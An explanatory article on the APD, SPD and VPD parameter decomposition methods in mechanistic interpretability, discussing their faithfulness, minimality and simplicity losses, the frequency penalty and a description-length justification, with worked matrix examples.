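The inner sum multiplies each entry of the part by the gradient for the corresponding weight. It estimates how much removing the whole part would change output $o$, assuming the output keeps changing at its current rate. The rest of the formula takes the root mean square of these estimates over all outputs.

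The estimate is exact for a network that only multiplies its input by the 2 by 2 identity matrix. On the input (2, 0), the two axis parts return (2, 0) and (0, 0), so their attributions are about 1.41 and 0. The diagonal parts return (1, 1) and (1, −1), so each has an attribution of 1. With $k=1$, the axis split reproduces the output by keeping the part with the nonzero attribution, while the diagonal split gets the output wrong because it has to drop one of two equally important parts.

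The error in the second run is APD's minimality loss. If $s_c(x)$ is 1 for the selected parts and 0 for the others,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{minimality}}=D\Big(f(x\,|\,\theta^*),\;f\big(x\,\big|\,\textstyle\sum_c s_c(x)P_c\big)\Big).$$

The researcher sets how many parts are selected by choosing $k$, and training reshapes the parts until that many are enough. The loss itself doesn't count parts, despite its name. Each update should also raise the selected parts' attributions on the input, which makes APD more likely to select them again.

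The parts outside the top $k$ get no gradient from the loss. Filan suggested training those parts to matter less on the input, and Sharkey couldn't recall having tried it. Braun and colleagues did try dropping $k$ and penalising $\sum_c|A_c(x)|^p$ instead, with $p \le 1$. This worked less well in early experiments, and they don't know why.

### The guess and the gradient

A fixed $k$ would force every input to use the same number of parts. APD avoids this by applying the limit to the whole batch. For example, with $k=1.28$ and 2,048 inputs, it keeps the 2,621 highest attributions in the batch, however they are distributed among the inputs.

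That value comes from the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Each of the 100 input features was present in 1% of inputs, so an input contained one feature on average. Braun and colleagues chose a slightly higher $k$ so that a batch would almost never contain more features than APD could select parts for. They could do this because they had designed the data. Sharkey told Filan that they searched for values of $k$ that recovered the mechanisms they already knew were there. Nobody has this information for a language model, and a poor guess pushes APD to split one mechanism across several parts or to combine several mechanisms in one part.

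The attributions are also unreliable because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the weights, whereas ablation can remove a part completely. Sharkey's example is an attention head that already concentrates on one position in the text. A head scores each position, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive shares that sum to 1.

Suppose two positions have scores of 10 and 0, so that the first receives a share of 0.99995, and a single part of the weights supplies the whole score of 10. At this point, the share's rate of change with respect to the score is only about 0.000045. The gradient estimate for removing the part is ten times that, or about 0.00045. Actually removing it would make both scores 0 and cut the share to one half. The true effect is about 1,100 times the estimate, so APD could easily leave this part out of the top $k$.

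Mistakes of this kind build up during training, because the wrongly selected parts are then trained to do the job. Bushnaq and colleagues add that a hard cut-off makes training unstable, since a tiny change in the attributions can swap one part for another. To fix the gradient problem, Braun and colleagues had suggested either using integrated gradients, which average the gradient over a range of points instead of taking it at one, or learning a mask for each part on each input. SPD develops the second idea.

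### How SPD predicts importance

SPD gives each rank-one subcomponent $u_cv_c^\top$ a small network of its own that predicts the subcomponent's causal importance. If $a(x)$ is the activation vector that enters the weight matrix, the prediction is

$$g_c(x)=\sigma_H\big(\gamma_c(v_c\cdot a(x))\big).$$

The dot product $v_c\cdot a(x)$ measures how strongly the input triggers the subcomponent. The function $\gamma_c$ is the small network, which has one hidden layer of 16 neurons in most of the experiments. The function $\sigma_H$ replaces negative results with 0 and results above 1 with 1, so a prediction can be exactly 0 or exactly 1.

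This predictor uses only the subcomponent's own dot product, which doesn't show whether later layers use what the subcomponent contributes. If they don't, the subcomponent is unnecessary even when it responds strongly to the input. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that some subcomponents may therefore count as active when they aren't needed, and suggest giving the predictors information from elsewhere in the network.

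They see little danger in making the predictors more powerful. With a sparse autoencoder, if only a very complicated function can find a feature in the activations, the network may not represent that feature at all. But SPD's predictors only predict which subcomponents can be ablated, and random masks drawn between $g_c(x)$ and 1 test those predictions.

To push the predictions down, SPD adds a penalty summed over the subcomponents of every matrix:

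$$\mathcal L_{\text{importance}}=\sum_c |g_c(x)|^p,\qquad p>0.$$

If every importance is either 0 or 1, this is simply the number of subcomponents that the input needs, whatever the value of $p$.

SPD multiplies the penalty by a coefficient $\beta$ and adds it to the reconstruction loss from the random masks. It needs both terms because the predictors can minimize either one alone, regardless of what the subcomponents contain. With only the reconstruction loss, the predictors can set every importance to 1. Every mask is then 1 and the network runs unaltered, so the error is zero however badly the weights are divided. With only the penalty, they can set every importance to 0, which would mean that no input needs any part of the network.

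The identity matrix shows how the two losses work together. Take the axis split and the input (2, 0). The second part returns zero under any mask, so only the penalty affects its importance, which falls to 0. If the first part has importance $g$, its mask is equally likely to fall anywhere between $g$ and 1, and the squared error averages $\tfrac43(1-g)^2$. With $p=1$, training minimises

$$\tfrac43(1-g)^2+\beta g,$$

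and the minimum is at $g=1-\tfrac38\beta$ as long as $\beta$ is below $\tfrac83$.

| Coefficient $\beta$ | Importance of the needed part | Importance of the idle part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.996 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0 |
| 8/3 or more | 0 | 0 |

Any small positive $\beta$ separates the needed part from the idle one. Bushnaq and colleagues say this holds generally when training has no noise, the arithmetic is exact and idle mechanisms have no effect on the output. In networks with superposition, idle mechanisms interfere a little, so $\beta$ has to be large enough to outweigh this interference but not so large that it suppresses real contributions.

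When Bushnaq and colleagues set $\beta$ too low on the 100-function network, several subcomponents of one matrix counted as important for a single feature. When they set it too high, importances that should have been 1 were far below that, and the reconstruction error rose. They recommend checking that the decomposed network performs almost as well as the original and that most inputs have some importances equal to 1. They also suggest comparing the reconstruction error with the interference expected from superposition. Choosing $\beta$ still requires judgement, although they found the results much less sensitive to it than to $k$.

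An importance slightly below 1 does little harm, because it only sets a lower limit for the mask and doesn't shrink the subcomponent's weights. A value of 0.95 means that removing up to 5% of the subcomponent would have little effect.

### Why splitting a needed part does not pay

A penalty on a sum of powers can backfire if a method can lower it by cutting one thing into several. Sparse autoencoders have this problem when $p$ is greater than 1. Suppose a dictionary entry is active with strength $a$, so that it adds $a^p$ to the penalty. Replace it with $n$ identical entries, each active with strength $a/n$. They rebuild the same activation vector, and together they cost

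$$n\left(\frac an\right)^p=n^{1-p}a^p .$$

With $p=2$, splitting a feature evenly across two entries halves the penalty, and splitting it across ten reduces it to a tenth. Training would then split every feature, so researchers who use such penalties on sparse autoencoders keep $p$ at 1 or below.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that SPD's penalty still lowered the importances when $p$ was greater than 1, and they used $p=2$ in most of their experiments. They believe this works because importance measures whether an input needs a part, not how much the part contributes. If someone splits a needed subcomponent in half, each half contributes half as much, but removing either one damages the output. Both halves therefore have an importance close to 1. Since $1^p=1$ for every $p$, the penalty rises from about 1 to about 2 whichever power is used.

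The argument depends on importances staying close to 1, so it holds at moderate penalty strengths but can fail at high ones. In the identity example with $p=2$, halving the needed part becomes advantageous when $\beta$ exceeds about 4.7. At that strength, the penalty has pushed the importance of the undivided part down to 0.22, and anyone following the checks above would have rejected the setting.

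Minimality only rules out cutting a part into pieces that act together on the same inputs. It doesn't rule out feature splitting, in which each narrower piece takes over some of the original part's inputs, so the sum condition has to prevent that.

### Four directions in a plane

Suppose the inputs to the identity matrix lie on both axes and both diagonals, with all four lines equally common. It would be convenient to have one part per line. The earlier sections used two projections onto the axes and two onto the diagonals, and each pair sums to the identity. All four therefore sum to twice the identity:

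$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Halving each part restores the correct sum. On the input (2, 0), the halved parts return (1, 0), (0, 0), (½, ½) and (½, −½), which add up to (2, 0). Only the second part returns zero, so the input needs the other three. By symmetry, a diagonal input also needs three parts.

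| Decomposition | Parts needed by an axis input | Parts needed by a diagonal input | Average | Sum of the parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two axis projections | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | identity |
| Two diagonal projections | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | identity |
| Four projections, halved | 3 | 3 | 3 | identity |
| Four projections at full size | 1 | 1 | 1 | twice the identity |

The last row describes how a transcoder could have one entry per line and activate only the entry that fits the input. A parameter decomposition can't use this solution, because the four parts together would double every input.

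Shrinking the pairs unequally doesn't help either. Scaling the axis pair by 0.9 and the diagonal pair by 0.1 also gives the right sum, but each input still needs three parts. In a plane, a rank-one part returns zero along only one line, so at most one of the four groups of inputs can do without it. With $n$ parts, the average input needs at least $\tfrac34n$ of them. Building the identity takes at least two parts, so the lowest possible average is 1.5. Requiring faithfulness raises the minimum from 1 to 1.5, and both the axis and diagonal splits reach that minimum.

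### Whether the sum condition leaves anything to find

In an online discussion of the SPD paper, one critic argued that requiring the parts to sum to the original weights stops the method from finding anything interesting. If the incoming features point in more directions than the space has dimensions, as in superposition, the critic expected SPD to return only a weight matrix's whole linear map, split into pieces that always act together. If the features are linearly independent, so that none is a combination of the others, SPD can give each its own part, but then there is no superposition to untangle. The critic also expected mechanisms in superposition to sum to *more* than the weights, because several computations use the same weights.

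The 2 by 2 identity matrix inserted into the pentagon network fits this description. Five projections, one for each feature's direction, sum to two and a half times the identity. Scaling each by two fifths makes them sum to the identity, but each one contributes something on every feature. SPD returned two pieces that act together, as the critic predicted.

A member of the SPD team replied that the argument overlooks the network's nonlinear functions. SPD returns a single linear map when the network uses the matrix that way. If a function such as the ReLU follows the matrix and isn't always active, SPD will usually find many separate subcomponents.

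The second matrix of the pentagon network shows how this can happen. It turns two hidden numbers back into five outputs, and the network then adds a bias to each and applies the ReLU. Suppose each feature's direction has length 1 and each bias is −0.35. Splitting the matrix into its five rows gives five parts, each of which reads one feature's direction and writes to one output. When only the first feature is present, at full strength, the first part writes 1 to its output. Two of the others write about 0.31 and the remaining two about −0.81. All four of these results are negative after the bias, so the ReLU sets them to zero. Scaling those four parts down by any amount doesn't change the network's output, so the input needs only the first part, although none of the other four returned zero. The five parts sum exactly to the matrix, whose rank is only two. The limit of $\tfrac34n$ doesn't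 apply, because a part can be idle without returning zero.

The team replied that in its theoretical models of superposition, the circuits' weights do add up to the network's weights. A network can't contain more circuits than it has weights, although its activation space can hold more feature directions than it has dimensions.

The critic then questioned the evidence from the 100-function network. SPD had split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per feature, and had left the matrix leading out of them as 50 pieces that act together. (APD had split the second matrix by feature as well, which Bushnaq and colleagues blame on a poor choice of $k$.) But the first matrix reads 100 linearly independent directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and *any* matrix acting on such inputs can be written exactly as 100 rank-one parts that each respond to one feature. The team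 member accepted this algebra and agreed that the network was a weaker test than the team had hoped. The split of the first matrix is therefore poor evidence that SPD can find hidden structure.

They still disagreed about the second matrix. The critic wanted one part for each computed function, showing where its result goes, and worried that SPD would be equally uninformative about the corresponding matrices in language models. The team member answered that writing out each result separately adds a lot of noise, so a network often performs best when it uses the outgoing matrix as one linear map, and SPD should then report one map. The team member admitted having assumed the opposite in earlier theoretical work, until a colleague pointed out the mistake.

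The nonlinearity argument rebuts the claim that SPD can only find an exact basis or a whole map. It doesn't settle whether a linear map that acts on many features should count as one mechanism or many, because the two sides wanted different things from a decomposition. The critic proposed a harder case, a layer that recognises more pairs of adjacent words than its input has dimensions. The team member expected SPD to find one subcomponent per pair in the incoming matrix. In the SPD paper's small networks, no matrix is shown splitting into more subcomponents than its larger dimension, though the team member mentioned a very preliminary result of that kind from a tiny language model.

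## Simplicity, or how much one part may contain

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a decomposition can meet the faithfulness and minimality criteria without dividing the network at all. If a single part contains all the weights, it matches the original network exactly. Each input needs only that one part, which is the lowest possible number, and there are no unneeded parts for an ablation test to remove.

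Merging two parts never increases the number of parts an input needs, because an input that needed one or both of them now needs only the merged part. Minimality therefore never gives a reason to keep parts separate, even in the extreme case of treating the whole network as one part. The simplicity criterion provides that reason by requiring each part to contain as little computational machinery as possible.

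Braun and colleagues saw minimality and simplicity conflict in APD. When they lowered $k$, the average number of components that APD selects per input, from 1.28 to 1 on the network that computes 100 functions, more components contained the full computation of two functions. Such a component reduces the minimality loss when the input features for both functions are present, but it increases the simplicity loss.

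### Rank and the Schatten norm

APD measures machinery by rank. A component can have nonzero entries in several weight matrices, so APD adds up its ranks over all of them. Let $P_{c,l}$ be the piece of component $c$ in matrix $l$, and let $s_c(x)$ be 1 if APD selects the component for input $x$ and 0 otherwise. The ideal simplicity loss is

$$\sum_c s_c(x)\sum_l \operatorname{rank}(P_{c,l}).$$

The simplicity term counts only the selected parts. The 2 by 2 identity matrix, left whole, adds 2 to the term on every input. If it is split into two axis projections, it adds 1 on an input that lies on an axis and 2 on any other. Splitting therefore helps only if some of the parts are inactive on some of the data. The coefficient $\alpha$ weights this term relative to the number of parts, and with $\alpha=0$ all the parts would merge back into the whole network.

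Rank is always a whole number, so a small change to the weights usually leaves it unchanged and gives training no direction to follow. APD uses a smoother quantity based on singular values. A matrix maps a certain set of perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions and stretches each by its own factor. These factors are the matrix's singular values $\lambda_m$, and the rank is the number of them that are not zero. APD replaces the rank with

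$$\sum_m \lambda_m^{\,p},\qquad 0<p<1,$$

which is the Schatten norm of the matrix raised to the power $p$. A few 2 by 2 matrices show how closely it follows the rank.

| Singular values | Rank | Penalty with $p=0.5$ | Penalty with $p=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (the identity) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 0.01 | 2 | 1.10 | 1.63 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As the second singular value shrinks from 1 to 0, the penalty decreases throughout, but the rank stays at 2 until the value reaches 0. The penalty therefore lets training move gradually towards a lower rank. With a smaller $p$, the penalty approximates the rank more closely, but most of its decrease happens when the singular value is already near zero.

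Unlike the rank, the penalty falls when the whole matrix shrinks. Halving every entry cuts it by 29% when $p=0.5$. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues report that APD's components for small superposition networks were only about 0.9 times as long as the weights they should have matched. They compare this to shrinkage in sparse autoencoders. A penalty on size is one possible cause.

Calculating every component's singular values at every training step would be slow, so APD stores each component's piece of a matrix as a sum of products $u_mv_m^\top$ and uses the product of the lengths of $u_m$ and $v_m$ in place of $\lambda_m$. Minimising the penalty tends to align these vectors with the piece's true singular vectors.

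### Pieces of rank one

SPD has no simplicity loss. Each of its subcomponents has rank one and lies in a single matrix, so Bushnaq and colleagues saw no need to train them to be simpler. The importance penalty already keeps the total rank of the subcomponents needed for an input low, because that rank equals their number.

The rank-one constraint saves a great deal of memory. In the language model that VPD decomposed, an attention matrix is 768 by 768, or 589,824 entries. A rank-one piece of it can be stored as two vectors of 768 numbers, or 1,536 in total. A full-size component like APD's would need about 28 million numbers.

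Braun and colleagues had already tried something similar when they trained APD on a version of the 100-function network that spreads its neurons over two layers. With $k=1.28$, APD divided some functions among several components, and with $k=1$, it again put two whole functions into some components. They then limited each component to rank one in each matrix. This prevented any component from containing two whole functions, because in this network that takes a rank above one. Almost no functions were divided among several components either, even with $k$ still at 1.28.

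Theories of computation in superposition also give a reason to expect low ranks. They suggest that a network can hold many components that don't interfere with one another only if each has a low rank or is confined to a few layers. Large trained networks may not follow these theories.

The constraint also breaks up mechanisms of higher rank, as it did with the identity matrix in the pentagon network. In the two-layer network, SPD splits the matrices that carry results out of the neurons into pieces, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpret as a single component of rank 50 that spans both layers. SPD doesn't group the pieces, but the researchers could do so by inspection because they knew what the network was supposed to compute. VPD adds an explicit grouping method for cases where nobody knows.

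### Two circuits in one piece

Rank one limits how much a piece can contain, but a single piece can still serve two unrelated purposes. Suppose two circuits use the pieces $u v_A^\top$ and $u v_B^\top$, which read different directions and write to the same one. Their sum is

$$u v_A^\top+u v_B^\top=u\,(v_A+v_B)^\top,$$

which also has rank one. The same is true if the circuits read the same direction and write to different ones. If no input uses both circuits, the merged piece is as good as the separate pieces by every measure so far. It has the same rank as each of them, and an input needs one piece either way.

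A small example shows how one piece can do two jobs. Let the following matrix feed two ReLU neurons:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

It turns the input (2, 0) into (2, −2), which the ReLU changes to (2, 0). It turns (0, 2) into (−2, 2), which the ReLU changes to (0, 2). One rank-one matrix thus passes on two different features, as long as only one of them is present at a time. If both are present equally, they cancel and the output is zero. The dot product with the reading direction (1, −1) is positive for the first feature and negative for the second. The matrix also splits into two rank-one pieces, one for each column:

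$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each piece now handles one feature and returns zero on the other. Most people would find this description clearer, but it doesn't reduce the number of pieces per input. (Splitting the matrix by rows would work equally well, because the ReLU would remove whatever the other row contributed.)

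Bushnaq and colleagues also saw signs that certain subcomponents in some VPD decompositions took part in several unrelated computations, usually two, with the computation depending on whether the subcomponent's dot product with the incoming activations was strongly positive or strongly negative.

They give a larger theoretical example from *Ping pong computation in superposition*, a post that describes a hand-built network. The network can work without any error because it uses exactly one of its circuits on each input.

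In Bushnaq and colleagues' version, 64 rank-one circuits share layers that are only 21 neurons wide. The circuits form groups of eight. Those in a group all read from the same neurons or all write to the same neurons, so their eight rank-one pieces add up to a single rank-one matrix. The network needs this matrix exactly when an input uses one of the eight circuits. Decompositions into eight pieces and into 64 pieces therefore have the same importance penalty, so minimality does not push VPD to separate the circuits.

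This undermines SPD's reason for dropping the simplicity loss. It also bears on Braun and colleagues' earlier hope that their criteria would yield separate cat and car mechanisms, and a "cat OR car" mechanism only if the network really had machinery for that combination. If separate cat and car circuits share a reading or writing direction and are never active on the same input, rank and the number of parts per input don't distinguish one combined part from two separate ones.

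### A penalty on frequent use

VPD's answer is to charge more for pieces that the network needs often. If $N_c$ is the number of positions in a batch of texts where the network needs subcomponent $c$, and the batch has $T$ positions in all, the two penalties are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{importance}}=\sum_c\frac{N_c}{T},\qquad
\mathcal L_{\text{frequency}}=\sum_c\frac{N_c}{T}\,\log_2(1+N_c).$$

This treats every causal importance as exactly 0 or 1. In training, $N_c$ is the sum of the importances raised to the power $p$.

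Splitting a piece in two never lowers the importance penalty, but it can lower the frequency penalty, which grows slightly faster than the number of uses. Suppose a batch has 1,024 positions and the network needs a certain piece at 512 of them. The figures below are calculated from the formulas, not measured in experiments.

| Decomposition | Importance penalty | Frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|
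| One piece, needed at 512 positions | 0.5 | 4.50 |
| Two pieces, each needed at a different 256 positions | 0.5 | 4.00 |
| Two pieces, both needed at the same 512 positions | 1.0 | 9.00 |

In the first row, for instance, the frequency penalty is $0.5\times\log_2 513$. Separating two circuits that never run together lowers it by 0.5, or about one unit per use of the original piece. Splitting one circuit into two pieces that always act together doubles both penalties.

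The reduction is larger for the ping pong network. If its 64 circuits are equally common and each position uses one of them, each group of eight circuits is active at 128 of the 1,024 positions and each single circuit at 16. The frequency penalty for one matrix is then about 7.01 if it is split into eight pieces and 4.09 if it is split into 64. The importance penalty is 1 in both cases.

Two circuits sometimes run at the same position, and separating them then raises the importance penalty. VPD gave the frequency penalty half the weight of the importance penalty. At that weighting, separating the two circuits in the first row still lowers the combined penalty if they overlap at up to about 44 of the 512 positions, assuming they are equally common and the split doesn't affect the network's output.

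Much of the frequency penalty simply adds pressure towards fewer parts per input. The logarithm contains the number of uses rather than their share of the batch, so a larger batch raises the penalty on each use. VPD's batches contained 64 texts of 512 tokens, or 32,768 positions. Each use of a subcomponent that is needed at every position adds about 8.5 units to the two penalties combined. In the finished decomposition, the average position needed 205 of the roughly 10,000 subcomponents that remained in use, so a typical subcomponent was needed at about 2% of positions. Each use of such a subcomponent adds about 5.7 units, of which only 1 comes from the importance penalty.

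Bushnaq and colleagues suggest starting with a frequency coefficient half as large as the importance coefficient. They find that if the frequency coefficient is too low, training tends to produce fewer subcomponents that each combine too many meanings. If raising it penalizes the number of active subcomponents too strongly, they advise lowering the importance coefficient.

### Why frequent pieces might need more bits

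The reason for choosing a logarithm comes from an argument about rounding. A computer stores a piece's entries with a limited number of bits, $b$, so the stored piece differs slightly from the ideal one. The argument has four steps:

1. Each extra bit halves the rounding error, so the error has a size of about $a_1 2^{-b}$ for some constant $a_1$.
2. The error does no harm where the network doesn't need the piece. Where it does need the piece, an error of size $\delta$ increases the KL divergence from the original output by about $a_2\delta^n$, where $a_2$ is a constant and $n$ is a positive whole number.
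3. If the network needs the piece at $N$ positions, the total damage is about $N a_2(a_1 2^{-b})^n$.
4. To keep this total below a fixed limit $\varepsilon$, the number of bits must satisfy

$$b>\frac1n\log_2 N+\frac1n\log_2\frac{a_2}{\varepsilon}+\log_2 a_1 .$$

Only the first term depends on how often the network needs the piece. If the damage grows with the square of the error ($n=2$), a piece needed four times as often requires one more bit of precision. Counting these bits at each of the $N$ positions where the network needs the piece gives a total that grows like $N\log_2 N$, the form of the frequency penalty.

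The argument assumes that an error of a given size does the same damage in every piece and at every position. This is unlikely to be exactly true, since some pieces affect the output much more than others. The argument also explains why a piece that is used often needs more precise numbers, but not whether it contains more machinery. A piece that is used often because it combines several circuits does contain more machinery, but a single circuit can also be used often.

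Bushnaq and colleagues don't rely much on the derivation to justify the penalty. They say they found the penalty largely by trial and error, that there are probably several ways to optimise for simplicity, and that they aren't confident theirs is the best. Any penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of uses would also favour separating circuits that run at different times.

### Where the measures disagree

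Rank, number of layers, frequency of use and ease of reading are all possible criteria for simplicity, and they can order the same parts differently. Even APD's total rank depends on how a network arranges a computation in layers. Suppose a circuit reads from one direction and writes to another, using neurons in a single layer. Its incoming and outgoing pieces each have rank 1, so its total rank is 2. If another network does the same computation with neurons spread over two layers, the total rank can be 4. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem, because they want their method to reflect the algorithm a network has learned rather than how the architecture divides up that algorithm.

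The problem may have affected one of their experiments. They built a network by hand that adds four trigonometric functions, each computed by its own ten neurons, typically spread across two layers. In the run they presented, APD mostly found one component per function, but some of the outgoing weights of two components ended up in others. They think the simplicity loss may have penalised weights too heavily for being alone in a layer, though they also suspect that hand-built networks are harder for APD to train on. They speculatively suggest replacing rank with a variant of the local learning coefficient, which measures how freely a network's weights can vary without harming its performance.

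Rank is also a poor guide to how easily a person can understand a part. The 768 by 768 identity matrix has the highest possible rank for its size, yet "returns its input unchanged" describes it completely. A rank-one matrix of the same size can be the product of two vectors containing 1,536 arbitrary numbers in total, with no short description in words. Braun and colleagues deliberately leave human understanding out of their definition of a feature, since a network may use concepts that people don't yet have.

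Frequency can conflict with readability too, because splitting a meaningful piece into narrower ones makes each of them rarer. Imagine that three activations record whether a text is in French, whether it is about cooking and whether it is about sport. A piece that reads the direction $v=(1,0,0)$ responds to French. The direction is also the sum of two others:

$$(1,0,0)=\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12\right)+\left(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,\tfrac12\right).$$

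If the pieces that read these two directions write to the same place as the original, they sum to it exactly. The dot products of the two directions with four kinds of text are as follows.

| Text | Original piece | First new piece | Second new piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, about cooking (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| French, about sport (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| English, about cooking (0, 1, 0) | 0 | ½ | −½ |
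| English, about sport (0, 0, 1) | 0 | −½ | ½ |

If all the texts are French, half about cooking and half about sport, each position needs only one of the new pieces. Over 1,024 positions, the split leaves the importance penalty at 1 and lowers the frequency penalty from 10.00 to 9.00. The combined loss is therefore lower with "French cooking" and "French sport" than with plain "French", although nothing in the network's weights treats the two topics differently.

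The result reverses when the data include English texts. The two new pieces cancel on those texts, so the ablation test counts both as needed. If half the texts are English and each language is evenly divided between the topics, the split raises the importance penalty from 0.5 to 1.5 and the frequency penalty from 4.50 to about 14.4. VPD's penalties therefore give a reason to keep the French piece whole only if the data include cooking and sport in other languages.

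Bushnaq and colleagues call the rank limit and the frequency penalty proxies and say they have no reason to believe these are the best ones. They ultimately want to simplify the computation itself, including the nonlinear functions that act on the weights' output, but both proxies depend only on the weights an input needs. The frequency penalty corrects one known flaw in rank as a measure of complexity, and they expect there may be others. In their view, nobody yet has a principled, general-purpose measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

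## Description length as the measure behind the criteria

A loss that adds up the number of parts and their ranks needs a way to weigh one against the other. Braun and colleagues do this by measuring both in bits. They define a network's mechanisms as the set of components that gives the shortest total description of its behaviour, averaged over the training inputs. The idea comes from statistics, where it is called the minimum description length principle. How well description length supports the three criteria depends on what the description has to contain.

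### Two-part codes

Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length principle in 1978 as a way to choose between competing explanations of the same data. Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that any regularity in data makes a shorter description possible, so the explanation that compresses the data most has captured the most regularity.

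The earliest version uses a code in two parts. For data $D$, it selects the hypothesis $H$ that minimises

$$L(H)+L(D\,|\,H),$$

where $L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and $L(D\,|\,H)$ is the number needed to state the data to someone who already knows the hypothesis. If $H$ gives the data a probability $P(D\,|\,H)$, then $L(D\,|\,H)=-\log_2 P(D\,|\,H)$, because an efficient code has short codewords for likely data.

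Suppose the data are a string of 10,000 binary digits, of which 2,000 are ones in no apparent order.

| Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros and ones are equally likely | about 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| One digit in five is a one | 14 | 7,219 | 7,233 |
| The digits are exactly this string | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

If a hypothesis is too simple, describing the data with its help still takes too many bits, but a hypothesis that fits perfectly can take as many bits to state as the data themselves. The combined length of the hypothesis and the data described with it is shortest somewhere between these extremes.

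These totals are meaningful only if the sender and receiver agree on a code before they see the data. Otherwise anyone could give a favourite hypothesis a one-bit codeword, however elaborate the hypothesis is. Grünwald warns that the procedure risks becoming arbitrary, because the same hypothesis can have a very long description in one code and a short one in another. He is dissatisfied with authors who simply used codes that seemed reasonable to them. Rissanen at first proposed the code with the smallest worst-case total over all possible data. By 1996, for many common statistical models, he had replaced the two-part code with a single code that doesn't describe the hypothesis separately. Grünwald considers the choice of code no longer arbitrary in those cases, provided the models meet certain technical conditions.

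Rissanen intended the principle as a way "to learn useful properties from the data", not to identify the process that produced the data. He saw a model as a language for expressing regularities. Grünwald calls the preference for simple models a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. He does ask that the method find the right answer, given enough data, in the ideal case where one of the candidate models is true.

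Braun and colleagues think that finding components that are faithful, minimal and simple would justify the claim to have found the network's underlying mechanisms. That claim needs a separate argument, because some description will be the shortest in a given code even if the network has no distinct mechanisms.

### What an active part costs

The APD paper derives its formula from the case where every part has rank one and lies in a single matrix. APD's attributions measure how much each part matters on a given input. If there are $C$ parts and each attribution takes $\alpha$ bits to write down, a full list takes $\alpha C$ bits.

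Most of the attributions should be zero, so it is shorter to list only the others. Each entry then needs an index to show which part it refers to, and an index that distinguishes $C$ parts takes $\log_2 C$ bits. If $K$ parts are active, the list costs

$$K(\log_2 C+\alpha).$$

With 1,024 parts and $\alpha=8$, the full list takes 8,192 bits and the short list takes 18 bits per active part, so the short list takes fewer bits when at most 455 parts are active.

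Braun and colleagues treat a part of higher rank as several rank-one pieces that always act together. Two such pieces cost $2\log_2 C+2\alpha$ bits as separate parts. As a single part they share an index and cost $\log_2 C+2\alpha$. If $R_c$ is the rank of part $c$, summed over all the weight matrices, the description length for input $x$ is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{MDL}}(x)=\sum_{c\ \text{active}}\big(\log_2 C+\alpha R_c\big)
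=\log_2 C\cdot K(x)+\alpha\sum_{c\ \text{active}}R_c .$$

The term with $K(x)$ counts the active parts, which is minimality. The term with $R_c$ adds up their ranks, which is APD's ideal simplicity loss. Both criteria and their relative weighting therefore follow from this code, since each extra active part adds $\log_2 C$ bits and each extra rank adds $\alpha$. Braun and colleagues expect $C$ to stay below the number of weights, at least in theory, so an index would take at most 25 bits even for a network with 28 million weights.

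Faithfulness doesn't follow from the code. The formula reaches its minimum, zero bits, when no part is active on any input. Braun and colleagues therefore add their faithfulness loss as a separate term:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{faithfulness}}+\beta K(x)+\alpha\sum_{c\ \text{active}}R_c .$$

In Rissanen's two-part code, a poor fit takes extra bits to encode, so accuracy and brevity are both measured in bits. The squared error in the weights is not measured in bits, and the derivation gives no way to convert it. The coefficient $\beta$ also absorbs $\log_2 C$, so researchers can adjust how much the number of parts counts relative to their ranks.

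One can still defend the arrangement by treating faithfulness as a constraint that specifies which network is being described. Description length then selects among the decompositions that add up to that network. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes a closer connection, in which measures of faithfulness and of complexity are both workable substitutes for minimising a single description length.

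### The identity matrix in bits

The 2 by 2 identity matrix shows how the formula combines the two criteria. Let every input lie on one of the axes, and let $\alpha$ be 8 bits.

| Decomposition | Bits per index | Active parts | Total rank of active parts | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two axis projections | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 8 = 9 |
| Two diagonal projections | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 + 16 = 18 |
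| The matrix left whole | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 + 16 = 16 |

The whole matrix needs no index because it is the only part. Even so, the axis split has the shortest description. In the earlier sections, counting parts per input ruled out the diagonal split, but only rank counted against leaving the matrix whole. Description length is a single number that favors the axis split over both.

The axis split takes $1+\alpha$ bits and the whole matrix takes $2\alpha$, so leaving the matrix whole takes fewer bits only if $\alpha$ is below one bit.

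It also depends on the data. Suppose that a share $q$ of the inputs lie on an axis and the rest need both axis parts. The axis split takes $18-9q$ bits on average, which is less than 16 only if $q$ is above two ninths, or about 22%. In the pentagon network, almost every input needed both pieces of the inserted identity matrix. Under the formula, leaving that matrix whole therefore gives the shorter description, and the SPD researchers did interpret it as one component of rank two.

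### When two parts should merge

The same comparison applies to any two rank-one parts. Braun and colleagues say that $\alpha$ determines how often two parts must be active together before merging them shortens the description, and so sets the resolution of the decomposition. The exact threshold below follows from their formula with $C$ held fixed.

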